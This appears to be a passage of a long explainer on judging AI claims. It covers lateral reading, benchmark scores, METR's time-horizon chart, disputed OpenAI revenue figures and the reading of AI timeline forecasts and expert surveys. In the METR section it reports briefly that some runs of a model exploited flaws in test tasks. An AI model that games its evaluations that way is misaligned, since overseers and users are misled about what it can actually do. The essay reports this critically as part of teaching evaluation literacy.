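2. **See who measured and who paid.** METR is a nonprofit and has no AI model to sell, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from another report that month.
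3. **Learn exactly what they counted.** METR measures tasks by how long a person would need for them. The week in the headline is therefore a person's week, and most of the tasks are in software.
4. **Look for an independent measurement.** The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own staff's work, with less flattering results.
5. **Check the date and the model version.** The claim concerns GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so it says nothing about the chatbot someone tried last year.

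Going back to the first source matters because ten news articles that repeat one source are still one piece of evidence. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), by the science journalist Jon Kåre Time, cites scholars who find that reporters frequently pass on what their sources tell them without verifying it, as long as nothing contradicts it.

### Lateral reading

The quickest way to find out who is behind a page is *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page after a glance and searching for what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford described the habit in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two American medical bodies. The American Academy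 of Pediatrics is the main professional association of US children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Many of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and most of the students preferred the College. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, domain name, references and tone, all of which its owner controls. The fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. (With 10 people in each professional group, the study is too small to say how large the gap is in general.)

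Other trials show that people can learn the habit quickly. *Improving university students' web savvy* (McGrew and colleagues, 2019) covers 67 students in four sections of a university writing course. Students in the two sections that had two 75-minute lessons were more likely to improve between a first and a second test than students in the other two. In a larger trial, *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues trained teachers across an urban school district to give six 50-minute lessons in a compulsory government course. Among the 499 students, those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online material than those in matched classes that did not. These trials measured skill on test items soon after the lessons, so they are weaker evidence about what students do at home a year later.

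Searching the web to check a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024). The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which happened more often when they pasted in the story's own headline. Searching for the name of the organisation behind the claim, plus a word such as "funding" or "criticism", is safer than searching for the claim's wording.

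### Reading a benchmark score

Many factual claims about AI are benchmark scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Those are the company's own figures. With the testers' standard software, the ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7%. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton, Narayanan and Mitchell compared AI testing to a car industry in which only the manufacturers crash-test their cars.

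A good place to start is the benchmark's tasks. Most benchmarks publish a few samples, and reading them for ten minutes is often more informative than the score. The choice of tasks can also determine which model scores highest. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a mathematician and a programmer could correctly name different models as the best.

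The next step is to find out what 0% and 100% mean. On a test with four answers to choose from, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect. Some answer keys may be wrong, so a score of 100% may not mean that every answer is correct. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks and verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A score near 100% may also show only that the test has become too easy to tell models apart. Near the top, it helps to count failures, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures.

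A model's share of the points can also overstate the share of jobs it can do, because a research article that earns two-thirds of the points may still need a person to redo the important part. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored the results against a rubric. The top models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

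A model's training text may also include a published test and its solutions, so the model can score well without being able to do the work. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time lost little, so leaked answers were a real problem but did not explain most of the leading models' success. A lay reader can check whether the testers kept their questions private or wrote them after the model's training ended. Neither safeguard helps if a company trains its model on very similar exercises, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a student for a school exam.

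The last thing to judge is how closely the test resembles real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, but much of a job can't be marked that way. Narayanan pointed out in a 2025 conversation that lawyers don't spend the day answering bar exam questions, and that courts had sanctioned many lawyers for filing briefs with citations invented by chatbots. Models have improved a great deal since then, but passing an exam is still stronger evidence that a model can do the exam than that it can do the job.

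### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely shared measurement in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep posting screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though the chart measures something narrower.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. Staff collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. They pay skilled professionals to attempt them and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI model on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve falls to 50%,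 and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

The two figures can be far apart. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a *b* of about 0.81, which gives the rest of the curve:

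| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failure. An AI that succeeds half the time is useful if a person can see at a glance whether the work is right, but even 80% is too low if mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 29 seconds, but that number is unreliable. One of the method's main designers warned in a note for METR (2026) that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. He added that even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one, because a single simple curve produces both.

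Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The chart is often misread. A time horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that it works alone for eight hours. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, while an experienced employee already knows the project, so the figure also doesn't mean that the AI can do a day of anybody's job. Horizons for software don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's designer put the horizon for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and the horizon of one 2025 model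 for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

The figures are also imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Estimates can also change when the model hasn't. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new set had been timed with actual people, and the times for the rest were estimated.

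The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could, however, make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the statistician Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and so appear as equal steps on the chart.

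By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR then warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that some runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR endorsed none of these figures.

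The newest published value comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate, so the task length for 80% success is probably much shorter. If the work-week estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, which used to be typical, the true value could be anywhere from half a work week to two work weeks.

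In the same update, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

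Naam argues that the gap is much wider. He compared horizons implied by benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of taking them from METR, and because some tasks in a company's real workload may be impossible for anyone. Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, had published no comparable data. Still, METR and Epoch also find that AI does worse on messier work, so the finding that benchmarks overstate AI's performance in real work is well supported. The claim that "AI can do a week's work" is roughly right for well-defined software tasks that a computer can check, but it overstates what AI can do in most other jobs.

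### OpenAI's $70 billion

Checking a company's revenue takes no knowledge of AI. In late September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. Mills's outlet, Axios, had also reported the higher figure.

The difference lies in what the company counts. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic's method records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue Anthropic's way, and that figure reached the press without its explanation. If OpenAI kept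 half of each such sale (an invented share), then $40 billion of partner sales would count as $20 billion by its own method, and the remaining $30 billion would be the same under both:

- OpenAI's method: 30 + 20 = $50 billion
- Anthropic's method: 30 + 40 = $70 billion

Lateral reading alone would not have caught this error, since a reader who searched in September would have found reputable outlets agreeing on $70 billion, all relying on the same information for investors. Two ordinary checks would have raised doubts. The first is to compare the number with the previous one. In mid-August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) had passed on a Bloomberg report of a little over $40 billion, so $70 billion implied growth of up to 75% in about six weeks. The second is to ask what the number includes. On 3 September, weeks before the error spread, Axios' *Anthropic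 and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned that the two companies treat cloud sales differently.

The corrected figure of close to $50 billion had better evidence behind it than the original $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* attributes the correction to documents shared with OpenAI's backers and reported by the Financial Times, which gave the figure as of the end of September. However, $70 billion is still the better figure for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, because comparing $50 billion with Anthropic's published revenue, or adding the two together, mixes two methods of calculating revenue.

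The word "annualized" also needs checking, because it means the company took its sales from a recent period and projected them over a year. If that period is a month, $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion in that month, and actual sales over a year may be higher or lower than $50 billion. Revenue also doesn't show whether a company makes a profit. Mills advises readers to distrust profit claims too, unless they come with full financial statements.

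### Trying the systems oneself

A non-expert can also test a claim about AI by using the AI themselves. This gives them first-hand evidence that no company has selected. They can also learn things that benchmark scores leave out, such as how much explanation a task needs and whether mistakes are easy to spot. This works best in the user's own field. Narayanan has found that people in a profession usually understand AI's limits in their work better than AI researchers do, because researchers tend to judge a whole job by one narrow test.

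Trying AI yourself can make it look worse than it is. Free versions often run a weaker model or allow it less time to reason, and many people still judge AI by something they tried a year or two ago. In the Princeton conversation, Narayanan recalled Mitchell's example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and replied that there was none, because the chatbot had passed the request to a separate image generator and had no access to the result. About a week before the conversation, Google and OpenAI had released systems that seemed to fix the problem.

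Trials can just as easily make AI look better than it is. People tend to ask common questions whose answers are all over the internet, and a fluent reply on an unfamiliar subject sounds right whether or not it is. A short trial can also miss failures, since a system that fails one time in ten will get through ten prompts without failing 35% of the time. Obvious mistakes have also become rarer. Mollick, who used Anthropic's model before its public launch, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. A casual user is likely to miss them.

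Comparisons between models need even more trials. The reviewer Nate Herk spent 100 hours testing GPT-6 Astra against Fable 5.1 in 15 scenarios, and Astra won 10. The news site AInauten objected that this was not solid evidence because the test setup and full results had not been published. Chance could also explain the result, since two equally good systems would produce a split at least that lopsided, with either one ahead, about 30% of the time.

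A more careful trial takes an afternoon. It uses about ten tasks from your own recent work, some of them difficult, for which you know what a good result looks like. You write down what would count as a pass before you start, then run each task three times on the best model you can get, in a new conversation each time, because answers vary. You also record the model's exact name and the date, and keep the tasks to repeat when a new version comes out. Narayanan does something similar by playing rock-paper-scissors with every new chatbot. He lets it go first, beats it each time and asks how he won, to see whether its answer mentions that it revealed its move before he chose his. Almost none had passed when he described the test in 2025, but current chatbots may do better, and checking takes a minute.

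## Reading a forecast or an expert survey

Readers can check what a forecaster predicted as soon as the forecast is published, even though they can't check whether it was right until its date arrives. News reports often misstate what AI forecasters predicted. A journalist may confuse the year a forecaster thought most likely with the year by which they expected the event to happen, or a headline may leave out a condition. The story is then wrong even if every number is copied correctly from the source.

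### The most likely year and the median year

There is more than one way to boil a timeline, with its probabilities spread over many dates, down to a single year. The *modal* date is the one the forecaster thinks most likely. The *median* date is the one by which they see a 50% chance of arrival. For AI milestones the median is usually later, because a milestone can come only a few years earlier than the likeliest date, but it can come decades later or never. Here is an invented forecast from the start of 2025:

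| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 9% | 46% |
| 2030 | 7% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that the milestone comes after 2027 or never.

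Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named *AI 2027* after the year they then considered most likely. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, a method that tends to produce early dates. Suppose a milestone needs two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at each stage will describe reaching the milestone in four years, which has only a 36% chance of happening. There is a 48% chance that exactly one stage takes ten years, so twelve years is both the most likely total and the median.

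At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) said the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence, though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* made the same comparison. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc, went furthest, claiming in its opening that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies out in only one of them, in 2030.

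The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. The old 2027 date was a mode, the single most likely year. The new dates came from running the model with every input set to its median, which doesn't give the median of the model's results. In the two-stage example, each stage has a median of two years, which adds up to four, but the median total is twelve. The website's default settings also used the inputs of Eli Lifland, who expected later dates, while the articles presented the results as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's date for an automated coder, and about a year and a half earlier for AGI.

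The fair comparison is between one person's medians for one milestone at different times. These are for AGI, which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
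| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The oldest figures are rough reconstructions, and the last row applies the shift of "about 1.5 years sooner" that the AI Futures Project announced that month. Between the scenario's publication and the news stories, Kokotajlo's median became about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Those were real changes, but the press reported a seven-year move, from 2027 to 2034, which was nearly three times Kokotajlo's change and twice Lifland's. Kokotajlo had moved his median by twenty years during 2020.

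A careful reader could have spotted the problem from the articles alone. Both The Guardian and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", which contradicts their comparison. The Independent also described the change as a delay of about three years, but moving from 2027 to 2034 would be a delay of seven. The forecasters deserve some of the blame, since the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

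A median also leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave three dates each for an automated coder, the AI that a company would sooner keep than its human software engineers:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
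| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agree on the earliest plausible date, and their medians are only 14 months apart. But Halstead thinks it quite possible that the forecast milestone will still not have been reached in 2031, while Kokotajlo thinks this very unlikely.

### What a forecast assumes

In the same August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were for the real world or for a world in which nobody slows AI down. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group decided that all its forecasts from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

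That assumption became much more important in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

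The post's title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which sound more certain than the forecast itself. The post gives a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, and anyone at the lower end of that range still has a median of 2028 or later. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it covers only the case where the industry does not heed the post's own call to pause.

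If a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development, a reader who wants a real-world figure has to account for the chance that somebody does. Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. Their overall figure is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Two people who quote 50% and 35% may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in whether their figure includes the chance of a slowdown.

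### The 23% chance that nobody gave

The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report, in late 2025, wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Newspapers and bloggers like to quote this kind of figure.

The institute showed the panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were therefore predictions of vote shares, not of the probability of each scenario. The two can differ widely, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well give her a 90% chance of winning.

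The difference can be large. Take a panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Asked how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", she should answer

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The institute asked about the share of panellists who would pick "rapid". Suppose she expects 90% of them to pick it in a rapid world and 20% to pick it otherwise. The average share is again 36%, which is her best answer under the squared-error scoring the institute used. If it had scored her by the unsquared error, her best answer would be 20%, because she expects that share in 77% of cases. So she could correctly write down 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring, without changing her mind about AI.

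A more troubling problem is that nobody can work backwards from the published 23% to what the experts believed. If a panellist with the same expectations about her colleagues answered the question as written and put 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 4%. If she expected only 10% of the panel, rather than 20%, to choose "rapid" mistakenly, it would be about 16%.

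Two readers noticed the mistake and wrote to the institute, which corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but some panellists may have answered a different question. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread it. The original report confused a share with a probability, so some panellists probably made the same mistake.

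The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote of the panel gives a definite result for scoring everyone's accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report, which had 18 questions and supported each main finding in several ways. That seems a fair defence of the report, but this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it on its own.

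One of the critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected much less still had to choose one of the three scenarios, and calling such a world slow may have raised people's expectations slightly. One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario could still be the "best matching" choice for someone who expected even slower progress, and that some people thought it had already happened.

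### The median year of 2050

LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the result under a heading that ends "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The typical expert's answers imply a chance of AGI by 2050 closer to 40%, though most readers would take the heading to mean 50%.

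The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen *if* it happened, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

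| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls in the later 2050s. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40% too.

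These sums are approximate because they combine the medians of a group, and the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Three invented experts show how far off the result can be:

| Expert | AGI by 2100 | By 2050, if by 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

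Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 28.5%. If the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, the same person is in the middle on both questions, and the product equals the median overall chance. That seems likely to be roughly true of the real panel, but only someone with the individual answers can check.

The definition of AGI is also uncertain. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but having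 no cost limit makes the footnote's definition easier to meet, so it isn't clear which kind of AGI should arrive first.

The event is again a vote of the panel, which may agree too early, too late or about something else. The survey also closed before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof. Even before it closed, a new model had nearly reached the level on METR's benchmark that the median expert predicted for the end of the year.

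### Averages, medians and favourite answers

The same wave shows why it matters how a survey combines people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effect by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, more than any other level. But they also gave a combined 35% to the levels above it, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which is reserved for something like the rise of humans. It is therefore accurate to report that experts consider an effect like electricity's the most likely level, and equally accurate to report that they see about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI (level 9 or 10) by 2040.

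That 35% looks odd next to the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AI could transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI, which may explain some of the difference. Some may also come from how the answers were combined, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. If five experts give an event 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%, their median is 10% but their average is about 27%, because a few high answers can raise an average without changing the median. Neither figure is the "true" expert view, since the median is only the middle answer and the average also depends on how far the other answers are from it.

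Either number can hide a wide split. In LEAP's first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems.)

### Two wordings, decades apart

In 2023, Katja Grace put her questions about tasks and occupations to thousands of researchers who had recently published on AI, and the answers were again decades apart. The dates are now mainly of historical interest. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours of expert forecasts, summarises the results. When Grace asked when AI would do every *task* better or more cheaply than people, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of all *occupations*,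 the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079. The median for occupations must therefore be more than 32 years later than the median for tasks.

Occupations are bundles of tasks, so the answers should have been close. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where AI does everything better but people still prefer a human priest, or that they may not have thought carefully. Another pair of answers favours the second explanation. Respondents put the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job at 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043, yet they gave a 25% chance that AI would do *every* task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s. Every task includes the tasks in AI research, so the chance for that one job should be at least as high.

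A lay reader can check whether the answers to any survey are consistent. If one event can't happen without another, the second has to be at least as likely as the first. Answers that break this rule are a reason to distrust exact dates, though they don't prove that the respondents know nothing.

Comparing answers to the same wording over time is safer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for "every task" moved 13 years earlier. Any flaw in the question was present in both years, so the shift is decent evidence that researchers had come to expect this sooner, even if neither date deserves much trust.

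### Who answered

The same review compares several groups of forecasters, whose answers differ partly because of who they are and when they answered:

| Group | Asked in | 25% chance of AGI by | What the group meant by AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Every task better or more cheaply than people |
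| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | 2048 | Four conditions, including robotics |
| Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | The same four conditions |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | February 2026 | 2029 | The same four conditions |

The 33 superforecasters and Samotsvety all had excellent records and used the same definition, but the dates they forecast are 19 years apart. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, which could mean that they knew more or that people already impressed by AI are more likely to study it. 80,000 Hours considers the shared definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote office jobs.

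Charts that compare many forecasters have to treat their different definitions as if they were the same. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, plotted several well-known forecasters under a single definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, and admitted that for some of them this was "a bit of a stretch". It also had to leave out most of the famous people in AI, because they rarely make specific predictions and almost never update them. Such charts therefore show the views of people who like making forecasts about AI.

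Self-selection can distort a survey even when its organisers invite a fair sample. Suppose they write to 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom expect AGI within twenty years. If 30% of those 300 reply, but only 10% of the other 700 do, the organisers receive 90 replies from people who expect AGI by then and 70 from people who don't. They will report that 56% of researchers expect AGI within twenty years, when the true figure is 30%. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't correct the error if the two groups still replied at those rates. The overall response rate here is 16%, which a careful report would disclose, but a low rate doesn't by itself prove bias. If both groups had replied at 16%, the result would have been right. A survey's result is more credible when there is evidence that those who replied resemble those who didn't, for instance in seniority, country or field.

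Bias can also make an estimate too low. METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers and found gains of 4% to 20%, but it thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Forecasters use numbers like these, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from how much AI speeds up coding today. They cite surveys of Anthropic's staff in which the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. According to a footnote, the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. The 4 was a geometric mean (an average suited to multiples) from a later survey. Part of the rise may come from asking different people and summarising their answers differently. The forecasters allow for some bias and use a slower rate of growth.

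LEAP publishes enough about its panel for a reader to judge it. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so more than a third of the experts worked on policy. This probably has little effect on the results, because the institute found significant differences between the groups in only 32 of 408 comparisons, little more than chance would produce. The sample of the public is less reassuring, because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The sample is weighted to match the US population, which can correct for having too few young people, for example, but not for having too many keen survey-takers.

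The best evidence of changes over time comes from asking the same people twice. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated these averages from the 264 people who answered both times, so new members joining the panel can't have caused the rise.

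### What a bare "p(doom)" leaves out

People in AI often state their fears as a number, *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some estimates: 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun gave no figure but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

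Estimates of the risk from AI may refer to different outcomes. Axios notes that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Which outcomes are counted can matter more than any disagreement about AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% when the question covered a wider set of disasters and a longer period.

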